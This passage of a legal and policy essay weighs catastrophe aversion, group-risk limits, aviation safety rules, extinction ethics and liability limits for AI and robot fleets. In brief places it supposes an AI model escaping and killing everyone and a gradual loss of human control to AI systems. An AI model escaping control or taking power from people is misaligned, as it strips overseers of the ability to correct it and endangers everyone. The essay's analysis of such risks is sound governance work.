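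These views would lead engineers to different choices. Suppose a company could divide the linked fleet among ten unrelated versions of the software, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths would still be 10, but the standard deviation would fall from about 316 to about 100. A catastrophe-averse regulator would pay for that change. An additive regulator would pay for it only if it also saved lives or prevented some other harm, and would object if having ten versions meant less testing of each.

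Catastrophe aversion can lead a regulator to reject a change that would make everyone safer. Suppose the country could replace the independent fleet with a linked one that had a 9-in-10,000 chance each year of a fault that killed 10,000 people. Expected deaths would fall from 10 a year to 9, and each person's own risk would fall by a tenth. A sufficiently catastrophe-averse regulator would still refuse, to avoid the chance of many deaths at once. As Rheinberger and Treich point out, catastrophe-sensitive rules can conflict with what every affected person would choose.

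Dying together is also not obviously worse than dying separately. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one will die. If they fly together, there is a 1-in-4 chance that all four will die and a 3-in-4 chance that nobody will. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought the family should fly together because that almost eliminates the prospect of bereavement. By contrast, the US President and Vice President travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. The reason in both cases is how the deaths would affect other people.

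### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with treating people equally. Keeney proved this mathematically in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), and an example with two people is enough to show why.

Suppose a town must decide how to divide a danger between Ann and Ben. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of dying, there is a 1 percent chance that both die (0.1 × 0.1), an 18 percent chance that exactly one does and an 81 percent chance that neither does. If the town instead shifts all the danger to Ann, she has a 20 percent chance of dying and Ben has none. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, but in the second they cannot both die.

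Most people would find the equal arrangement fairer, but it is also more catastrophic, because it is the only one in which both people could die. More generally, if the two risks are p + e and p − e, the chance that both people die is p² − e², which is highest when the risks are equal (e = 0). Someone who always prefers equal risks must therefore accept a greater chance that both die in return for a greater chance that both survive.

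*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich) emphasises that Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. If the town could arrange a 20 percent chance of exactly one death, with a coin toss deciding whose, Ann and Ben would each face a 10 percent risk but could never both die. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* records the philosopher John Broome's related objection that Keeney's idea of equity is the wrong one for people who care about fairness before the event. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) later separated the fairness of the risks people face beforehand from the fairness of who actually dies.

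Coin tosses of this sort are rare in factories but fairly easy to arrange with software. A robot company can send each update to 1 percent of its robots and wait before sending it to the rest. If the update contains a fatal fault that appears immediately, perhaps 100 people die instead of 10,000. The people near those early robots carry nearly all the remaining danger, which looks unfair, but the company can choose a different 1 percent at random each time. Everyone's long-run risk is then equal, and much lower than before. A chemical plant faces Keeney's conflict because it has to be near somebody's home, but a robot company can mostly avoid it.

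### What people prefer when researchers ask them

Regulators have long assumed that the public fears deaths in one large accident more than the same number of deaths spread across small ones. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated that people seemed to accept a much greater total toll from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. Surveys mostly suggest the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list from studies about human lives, 13 suggest that people prefer the more catastrophic risk, three suggest that they prefer the less catastrophic one, and three are mixed.

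In one of the clearest studies, on the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20 percent agreed, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. When they had to allocate a safety budget, 23 percent wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. Swedish researchers found that the public also preferred to prevent frequent single deaths on the roads, but public administrators were evenly divided.

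Some studies do find catastrophe aversion. Itaoka and colleagues found it when they asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread and cannot control. Hubert and colleagues found a strong aversion among 22 senior French officials, though these officials were responsible for local safety and might have expected blame for a large accident.

The third exception is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified person for certain or to expose everyone in a group to an independent risk, with one death expected overall. Rheinberger and Treich report that when the group had 100 people, 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death. But the group risk carried only about a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths and virtually no chance of a disaster. When other researchers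 repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the group risk.

Small differences in wording also change the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save exactly 200, and the other had a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone and a 2-in-3 chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the programmes in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain result. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43 percent chose the certain result.

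Some of the apparent preference for catastrophe is a preference for fairness. L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin described 100 islanders who each had a 15 percent chance of dying from a disease, and a limited supply of serum. Sharing it equally would cut everyone's risk to 10 percent. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would cut their risk to 5 percent and leave the southerners at 15. Ten people would die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 respondents chose to share. By Keeney's logic, sharing is slightly more catastrophic, because the standard deviation is 3.0 deaths instead of 2.96. But the respondents almost always chose the option they had also called fairer, so they were surely thinking about the southerners rather than the spread of the death toll.

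Another explanation is that large numbers lose their emotional force. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people cared less about saving a given number of lives when more lives were at risk, an effect they called psychophysical numbing. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that people treated harm as proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. That study involved only a handful of deaths a year, but if the same power applied to 10,000 deaths, the linked fleet would have a harm score of 2.3, compared with 10 for the independent fleet.

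Writing that discount into law would be a mistake, because people who cannot feel the difference between 1,000 deaths and 10,000 have not decided that the additional victims matter less. Some of Rheinberger's respondents also said that planners should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but that rare large ones were random. That distinction makes little sense for the linked fleet, because its maker chose to put the same software in every robot.

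The surveys have other limits. Nearly all the questions were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the researchers typically told people to consider the deaths in isolation. The surveys are therefore a reasonable test of whether people object to deaths happening at once, and people mostly don't. They are much weaker evidence of how people would judge a disaster that also had wider effects, such as closing hospitals.

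### Limits that regulators already use

Some regulators limit large accidents separately anyway. They plot the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and draw a line that the frequency should not exceed. The slope of the line sets how much rarer deadlier accidents must be. If accidents ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, the permitted number of expected deaths stays the same at every size. If they must be a hundred times as rare, the rule is catastrophe-averse, because it permits fewer expected deaths from larger accidents.

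In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk from an industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside oil, gas and chemical installations. Parliament discussed the danger, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that this one may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

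Dutch authorities use a steeper line. Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on hazardous sites, required officials to compare each site's risk with a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000 of killing 10 or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026), a policy of the city whose port holds much of the country's chemical industry, keeps those values and explains that when the number of deaths is ten times higher, the chance must be a hundred times lower.

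The British criterion is a single point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, advised inspectors of major chemical sites. It extended the criterion to other death tolls by drawing a line through that point with the gentler slope. The two lines compare as follows.

| Deaths in one accident, at least | British limit, chance per year | Dutch reference value, chance per year |
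|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Multiplying the deaths by the chance gives 0.01 in every row of the British column, but in the Dutch column the product falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The British line therefore puts large accidents in a separate category without giving the deaths in them extra weight. Under the Dutch line, each death in a 1,000-person accident implicitly counts 100 times as much as each death in a 10-person accident.

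Neither country enforces its line strictly. Dutch law sets a binding limit of 1 in a million a year on the risk to a person living at a given spot near a hazardous site. It has never set a hard limit on group risk, according to LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials. In Rotterdam, a project that exceeds the reference value requires a fuller justification and a search for safer alternatives, after which the city may still approve it. According to the LPVL guide, the national government moved away from the graphs because neither administrators nor residents found that they matched how they thought about danger. Since January 2024 the law has relied more on mapping the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026),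 a draft decree, confirms that officials must still take group risk into account in these areas.

HSE has given conflicting guidance on whether deaths count for more when they happen at once. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that inspectors should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when deciding whether a safety measure costs too much. But in its withdrawn guidance, HSE preferred to use the expected number of deaths, because research had cast doubt on adding a separate mathematical weight for scale. HSE also recorded a policy there of not forcing companies to reduce risks that were a concern only because many people might die together.

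Using a line on a graph to judge risks can also rank them badly. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-4,000 chance each year of killing exactly 50 people and can cause no other accident. It breaches the British limit, although it kills an average of one person every 80 years. A second plant that stays just under the extended line at every size up to 1,000 deaths would pass, although it kills an average of one person about every 13 years. This example supports Rheinberger and Treich's complaint that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis.

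Applying the lines also requires deciding what counts as one activity. Extended to 10,000 deaths, the British limit would be 1 in a million a year, and the linked robot fleet would exceed it a thousandfold. The Dutch value would be 1 in 100 billion, which the fleet would exceed 100 million times over. The independent fleet would not appear on either graph, because its robots kill one person at a time. But regulators wrote both rules for single sites, and a thousand sites that each just met the British limit would together be about as dangerous as the linked fleet. A law on group risk for robots would have to state whether its limit applied to a household, a city, a company or every machine that runs the same software.

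### Aviation's one in a billion

American and European aviation rules require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner and kill many of the people aboard be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the European guidance, this number is based on past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred roughly once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The authorities assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

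The limit for catastrophic failures is stricter than the limit for less severe ones, but it need not give simultaneous deaths any extra weight. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of people, may happen up to once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure must be 100 times as rare. If a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, the two limits allow the same expected number of deaths per flight hour.

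The more useful precedent for robots is a second requirement, that no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe. Engineers satisfy it with backups, and they have to show that a single cause cannot disable both the main system and its backup. The rules require more rigorous software development and testing when a mistake could do more harm, and engineers don't usually assign a probability to software mistakes.

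The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer misjudges which failures are catastrophic. Its MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had not classed an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, so the rule against relying on a single component did not stop the design. The fault contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the whole fleet. The aircraft shared the fault but met the conditions that triggered it at different times, so regulators had more than four months to act between the crashes. If a robot fleet installed a fatal update overnight, regulators might have no time to act between the first death and the rest.

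### Overwhelmed hospitals, social breakdown and lost trust

Supporters of a special weight can point out that simultaneous deaths do damage that scattered deaths do not. The simplest example is the strain on hospitals. Suppose the linked fault injures 20,000 people badly enough to need emergency surgery, and half would survive with normal care. If the injuries were spread over many years, 10,000 people would die. If they all happened in one day, surgeons could treat only some of the injured, and perhaps 15,000 would die. The linked fleet is therefore worse, but only because its expected toll is 15 deaths a year instead of the 10 originally estimated. A regulator who uses the correct number doesn't need to give those deaths extra weight.

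Social breakdown is a stronger reason because it could do more harm than the deaths themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people with the certainty of killing 200. The expected deaths are equal, but he would give priority to the first, arguing that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That seems right. The survivors would lose much of their government, medicine and food supply, and many of them would die too. (If nobody survived, there would also be the loss of everyone who might have lived later.)

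But all of these are harms to particular people, and a complete forecast would include them. They also don't justify a weight per death that rises steadily from ten deaths upward. Gemeente Rotterdam says the Dutch reference value is meant to prevent social disruption, but an explosion that kills 100 people does not disrupt Dutch society ten times as much per victim as one that kills ten. The extra damage probably stays small until an accident exceeds what hospitals, the police or the power grid can handle, and then rises fast. That point depends on the place and on what fails. A software fault that killed 500 people and also shut down every ambulance could do more damage than one that killed 5,000 and left emergency services working.

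Loss of trust is harder to assess. The withdrawn HSE guidance includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator as part of "societal concern". Some loss of trust is a sensible response to evidence. If a shared fault makes one robot kill its owner, other owners of that model have reason to switch theirs off, and people who depend on a robot for medicine or meals may suffer. A regulator should count that suffering. But people may also abandon a technology that is safer than what it replaces, and if the law adds a penalty for whatever frightens them, it will protect them most from the most publicised dangers. Sunstein has criticised governments for responding to public fear in this way.

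There is still a practical case for a rough surcharge. Officials can estimate deaths more easily than a collapse of public order, and they tend to count harms that nobody has estimated as zero. Adding, say, 50 percent to the cost of any accident large enough to overwhelm a region's hospitals might be more accurate than adding nothing. Officials should revise the surcharge when better evidence arrives, and drop it if they have already counted the same harms elsewhere. They should also subtract something for Schelling's point that fewer people are left to grieve when whole families die together.

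Even if the calculation included every further harm, it would still be harder to discover that the linked fleet was more dangerous than expected. Suppose the manufacturer has underestimated the danger tenfold, and the true expected toll is 100 deaths a year. With the independent fleet, the authorities would probably suspect this within a month or two, because about eight people would be dying each month instead of one. With the linked fleet, the yearly chance of disaster would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The probability of ten years without a death would be about 90 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower one, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from such a decade about which figure was true. An insurer would have the same difficulty setting a premium, and would also have to pay every claim at once.

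This reason for treating linked systems differently is better than the belief that 10,000 simultaneous deaths are worse than 10,000 separate ones. It supports staged updates, a tested way to stop the whole fleet, and safeguards that don't run on the software they check. A regulator can require all of these before the first accident while giving every death the same weight.

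## Does permanence make extinction different in kind?

Survivors can usually rebuild after a disaster that kills many people at once, but nobody could rebuild after human extinction. Extinction would also kill more people than any other disaster, so judging how much its permanence matters requires comparing it with a disaster that kills nearly as many people.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers at the end of *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

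If the world's population is about 8 billion, the first war would kill some 7.9 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only deaths must therefore think the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit disagreed because the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild civilization. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so the second war might prevent nearly all of human history. He thought utilitarians would share his view because of the lost happiness, and people who care little about the sum of happiness would share it because of the science, art and moral progress that later centuries could have produced.

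In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there would be about 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8). The figure is much larger if humanity settles other planets. Bostrom concludes that people acting for the good of humanity should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok".

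Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020) and adds a reason that does not depend on counting future lives. Each generation inherits the work of those before it, so the generation that let humanity end would also betray its ancestors.

Counting the lost future could change whether a refuge is worth building. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone except 10,000 people in a self-sufficient refuge. The refuge saves 10 lives on average, a poor return if it cost billions of dollars. But if its occupants could eventually repopulate the planet, then by Bostrom's argument it would be one of the best investments a government could make.

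### Can anyone wrong people who never exist?

Many people think an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, it would not be wrong for everyone alive to freely choose not to have children, even though humanity would end, because no future person would exist to be worse off. Parfit (2017) called principles that imply this "deeply mistaken", because of what later generations could achieve. That reason is unlikely to persuade supporters of these principles, who doubt that achievements matter if nobody exists to miss them.

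Courts protect some people who did not exist when the defendant acted. In *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977), a hospital had given a 13-year-old girl incompatible blood, which injured the daughter she had more than eight years later. The Illinois Supreme Court let the daughter sue even though the mistake came before she was conceived. However, a claim like hers depends on the child being born, so people whom extinction prevents from existing never acquire one.

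Even future people who do exist may have no complaint. An energy policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so after two centuries it will have determined who exists. Suppose a government chooses a risky policy and an accident 200 years later kills thousands of people. The victims could not argue that the safer policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it. Parfit was sure the choice was still wrong but admitted he had not found the principle that explained why. He suggested hiding the problem from officials who decide on nuclear energy, because they would probably decide better if they believed the risky policy would make its victims worse off.

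Courts face a similar problem in "wrongful life" suits, in which a disabled child claims that the parents would not have had the child if a doctor had properly warned them. Most courts reject these claims, partly because they cannot compare a life with never having existed.

The 8 billion people alive today may have a stake in humanity's survival beyond their own. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a person learning that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after their own death. According to *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017), Scheffler thinks people would then lose their reasons to search for a cure for cancer and to do many ordinary things. If he is right, the law could protect later generations for the sake of people who already exist. This reason is weaker if extinction comes without warning, because nobody would have time to despair.

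### When very large numbers decide everything

Taken literally, Bostrom's figures would justify killing a million people to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Nobody can measure such a small change, and both sides of a dispute could claim one. A regulator might argue that delaying an AI model slightly reduced the risk of extinction. The developer might reply that the model could help stop a deadly pandemic, so the delay slightly increased that risk. With 10^16 lives on each side, the decision would depend on tiny differences between two guesses. Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems with very small probabilities and says maxipok is not an absolute principle.

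*Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that maxipok assumes the future will be either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If many outcomes lie between these extremes, choices that do not threaten humanity's survival can also have large, permanent effects. Examples include the values developers give to powerful AI systems and the design of early global institutions. This argument weighs against focusing only on existential risk, but it makes permanence more important because more decisions could have permanent effects.

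Defining a permanent loss is also difficult. Greaves (2023) asks in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* whether the definition should refer to a loss of humanity's potential or of expected value. Suppose a worldwide dictatorship had a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Humanity would still have the potential for a good future, but would have lost most of the value it could reasonably expect. A law that referred only to potential might not cover the dictatorship until it was too late to remove it.

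Regulators can avoid most of these problems when the risk is substantial. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and Ord's estimate of the total existential risk this century is far higher. That many expected deaths would justify strict regulation even if future generations counted for nothing, and the argument would be almost as strong if 1 percent of people were sure to survive.

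### When people judge extinction uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They replaced his 99 percent with 80 percent, so that recovery would seem more plausible, and did not specify the type of catastrophe. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked them in the expected order were then asked which difference was greater. The researchers counted participants who chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

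Other participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on reducing existential risk |
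|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. Schubert and his colleagues think that participants focused on the immediate victims and neglected the long term. The zebra and sterility results support the first explanation, although the American sterility result could be due to chance. The effect of the reminder supports the second, but the reminder also gave participants much of Parfit's argument, and half of the British group and most of the American group still disagreed with him.

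The test also registers concern about permanence only when that concern is very strong. With 8 billion people, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and the second would kill another 1.6 billion. A participant therefore had to treat the lost future as worse than 4.8 billion deaths to find extinction uniquely bad. Someone who thought it was as bad as 4 billion deaths would not have been counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. The experiments are good evidence that the public does not share Bostrom's priorities, but they do not show that people think permanence is unimportant. The high figures in the last row suggest that much depends on how good people expect the future to be, and no regulator can establish how good it will be.

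### The value of waiting to learn

Permanence can also justify caution when nobody's survival is at stake. Suppose a company can publish the weights of an AI model now or after a year of testing. Other people will copy the weights, so the company can never withdraw them. A safe model would bring $100 million in benefits in each of the next two years. But there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a flaw, which criminals would exploit in the second year, causing a net loss of $1.4 billion that year. Testing would reveal the flaw.

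The expected results, in millions of dollars, are:

- **Publish now:** 0.9 × (100 + 100) + 0.1 × (100 − 1,400) = 50
- **Test first:** 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Waiting is worth $40 million more than publishing immediately, because the company can use the test results before making a choice it cannot reverse. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. A regulator who asked only whether the benefits of publishing exceeded the costs would overlook this value and approve publication immediately.

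Now suppose the company keeps the weights secret and offers the model only through its own servers. If the tests find the flaw, it can switch the model off before the second year. Starting immediately is worth $190 million (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 100), so there is no reason to wait. The model and the chance of a flaw are the same as before, but the company can now stop the harm.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the company will learn something. If the tests could not detect the flaw, publishing in the second year would have an expected loss of $50 million. Not publishing at all would be better, with a value of zero, but publishing immediately would have been better still. Even with perfect tests, waiting would not be worthwhile if the chance of a flaw were below about 7 percent.

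In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he says they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. His separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios because of how bad the outcome could be. Separating the two makes sense, since a harm can be irreversible without being especially large.

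But every choice rules something out. Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. If the company's model could have helped develop a medicine, the deaths of patients during the year of testing would be permanent too. A rule against all irreversible harm would therefore forbid both publishing the model and delaying it for testing.

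Sunstein distinguishes between losses that are irreversible because they remove the flexibility to respond to new information and losses that are irreversible because nothing else can replace what was lost. A single death is irreversible in the second sense, but the survivors can still investigate it and change the law. Extinction is irreversible in both senses.

### Germany's ruling on freedom over time

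In March 2021 Germany's constitutional court relied on irreversibility to decide a case about the country's climate law. The law required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from the 1990 level by 2030, but left the plan for later years to the government. The complainants, who included children and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that the cuts were too slow.

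Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of the complainants' arguments. Its summary of the ruling, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that it did not find that Germany had failed in its duty to protect their lives and health, but did find that the law violated the freedom of those of them living in Germany. The constitution requires the country to become climate-neutral eventually, so generous emission limits before 2030 would mean stricter ones afterwards. Because almost everything people do still involves emissions, those later limits could restrict nearly every kind of freedom. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set more detailed rules for the period after 2030. Parliament acted in the summer of 2021, and also moved the target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

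Irreversibility mattered most for standing, the requirement that people show a sufficient injury of their own before a court will hear them. The full decision in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) explains that the complainants could sue before the later restrictions existed, because the current law might already have made those restrictions inevitable and a complaint could be futile by the time they arrived.

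The ruling did less for people who are not yet alive. The court said that the state's duty to protect life can extend to future generations, but that they "do not yet carry any fundamental rights", so nobody can enforce such rights on their behalf. The court also refused to let environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature". In property law, by contrast, courts sometimes appoint a representative for the unborn beneficiaries of a family trust.

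A similar case about AI would be harder to win. Scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide Germany can still emit, but there is no comparable budget for AI risk. The German constitution also has an article on protecting the natural foundations of life, under which legislators must consider "sufficiently reliable indications" of serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. If a court applied the same standard to AI, much of the argument would be about whether tests and expert forecasts were reliable enough.

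### Genocide and the destruction of a group

International law already treats destroying a group as a wrong distinct from killing its members. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, a person commits genocide by killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or by certain other acts, with the intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. These other acts include preventing births within the group and forcibly transferring its children to another group, so genocide can occur even if nobody dies.

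The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a crime is genocide. International courts have found that the killing of about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide. The Khmer Rouge regime caused well over a million deaths in Cambodia, but when a tribunal convicted two of its leaders of genocide in 2018, the convictions concerned only the Vietnamese and Cham minorities.

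When the UN General Assembly condemned genocide in 1946, one reason it gave was that humanity loses the cultural and other contributions of the groups that perish. This resembles Parfit's point about lost science and art. The Assembly's reasoning suggests that the law can recognise the permanent loss of something valuable, in addition to the deaths, without calculating how many people might have lived later.

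The analogy with genocide is limited because the survivors of a genocide, and the rest of the world, can mourn the group and punish those responsible, whereas nobody would be left to do so after human extinction. The Genocide Convention also requires an intent to destroy a particular kind of group "as such". A terrorist who wanted to kill everyone would destroy every such group, but might not have targeted any of them for what it was. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* therefore proposes a separate crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. That crime would not cover a company that recklessly risked everyone's lives but hoped that nobody would die.

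### McKinnon's crime of postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed a crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Prosecutors could act before a disaster happened, but they would need to show that the conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that could wipe out humanity if it continued. McKinnon compares this to drunk driving, which is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. States and large companies would be the most likely culprits, but individuals connected with them would stand trial.

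In one of her hypothetical examples, a US president ignores climate science and withdraws from the Paris Agreement. The agreement then fails and the world warms by 7°C. In another, a company cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the atmosphere. The company later collapses, the cooling stops and temperatures rise rapidly.

Suppose the head of an AI company releases a model after reading an internal forecast of a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will escape and kill everyone. The forecast would help prove that the executive knew about the danger, but it would be harder to prove that the release was "fit" to cause near extinction. McKinnon follows the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks that exact probabilities above a minimal level can be ignored if the possible loss is massive, the process that would cause it is well understood and under way, and prevention would not cost too much.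 The second condition is hard to meet for AI, which McKinnon lists among the dangers with much less evidence or reliable theory.

The comparison with drunk driving has the same weakness. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit by studying how often drivers at different levels kill people. They have no similar record of extinctions, so an executive might not know in advance which releases were crimes.

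Criminalizing postericide could also discourage companies from investigating risks. The executive in the example would have been safer from prosecution if nobody had written the forecast. McKinnon accepts that culprits might hide what they were doing and so increase the danger. Legislators could reduce both problems by defining the crime more narrowly, for instance as releasing a model that has failed a mandatory safety test or disabling a mandatory shutdown system. Companies would then know what was illegal and could not avoid liability by refusing to test.

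McKinnon's proposal is about extinction but does not depend on permanence. She considers the loss of future achievements irrelevant to the case for postericide, the crime she proposes, and bases that case on human security, people's reliable access to basic goods such as safety, food and health. A war that killed 99 percent of people would destroy the survivors' security even if their descendants eventually recovered. Basing the crime on security makes it easier to defend against people who think that nobody can wrong those who never exist. The proposed international crime of ecocide deals more directly with permanence. Under the definition in the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide*, environmental damage is "long-term" if it is irreversible or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.

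### Which rules depend on permanence?

Many special rules for extinction would make just as much sense for Parfit's first war, which kills 99 percent of people. Ordinary lawsuits would probably fail after either catastrophe, so regulators would need to act beforehand whether or not humanity could recover. The enormous number of expected deaths would also justify spending heavily on prevention and punishing people who recklessly created the danger.

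Permanence supports a different set of rules, and most of them apply to smaller harms too. Regulators should be stricter about publishing a model's weights than about offering the same model through servers that its developer can switch off. They should require a delay before an irreversible step when a test is likely to provide useful information in the meantime. Courts should sometimes hear a case early, as the German court did, if waiting would make any remedy useless.

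Only a few rules depend on the more controversial claim that the lost future matters in itself. One would be a rule requiring far more spending on a refuge than the lives of its occupants could justify. Voters can reasonably disagree about that, and Schubert and his colleagues' results suggest they would.

Permanence is also the best way to identify a catastrophe that kills nobody, such as a gradual loss of control to AI systems, which SB 53's definition doesn't cover. A report made after that loss would come too late, so a useful rule would have to require companies and governments, before handing over more control, to show that they could still take it back.

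## Why do damages awarded afterwards fail to deter the largest harms?

The law rarely requires a company to show in advance that it can undo a step. More often, it lets the company go ahead and relies on the prospect of damages to make it careful. This works only if the company could pay the damages. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay, and a large enough disaster would make even the richest companies judgment-proof.

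### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a mathematical model of accidents to study people who could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. It could pay for only about 1% of that harm. Disasters of that size do happen. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

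The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But courts could collect only $100 billion after the disaster, so the firm's expected liability is $0.1 billion a year. Suppose a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk.

| Each year | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Expected loss with it | $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
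| Saving | $5 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Saving minus the $1 billion cost | $4 billion gain | $0.95 billion loss |

A firm that cared only about money would refuse, because halving the risk would save it $1 billion only if the firm were worth $2 trillion.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm owes damages however careful it was. A negligence rule would give the firm only slightly more reason to take the precaution. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, a firm that took it would owe nothing even after a disaster, so the precaution would save it the whole $0.1 billion instead of half, but that is still only a tenth of the precaution's cost.

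The prospect of damages gives a firm even less incentive to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. An emergency shut-off that kept the harm to $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion would save society an average of $9 billion a year, but it would save the firm nothing because the firm would go bankrupt either way. If damages are $10 million per death, as assumed earlier, the firm runs out of money after 10,000 deaths and pays nothing for any beyond that.

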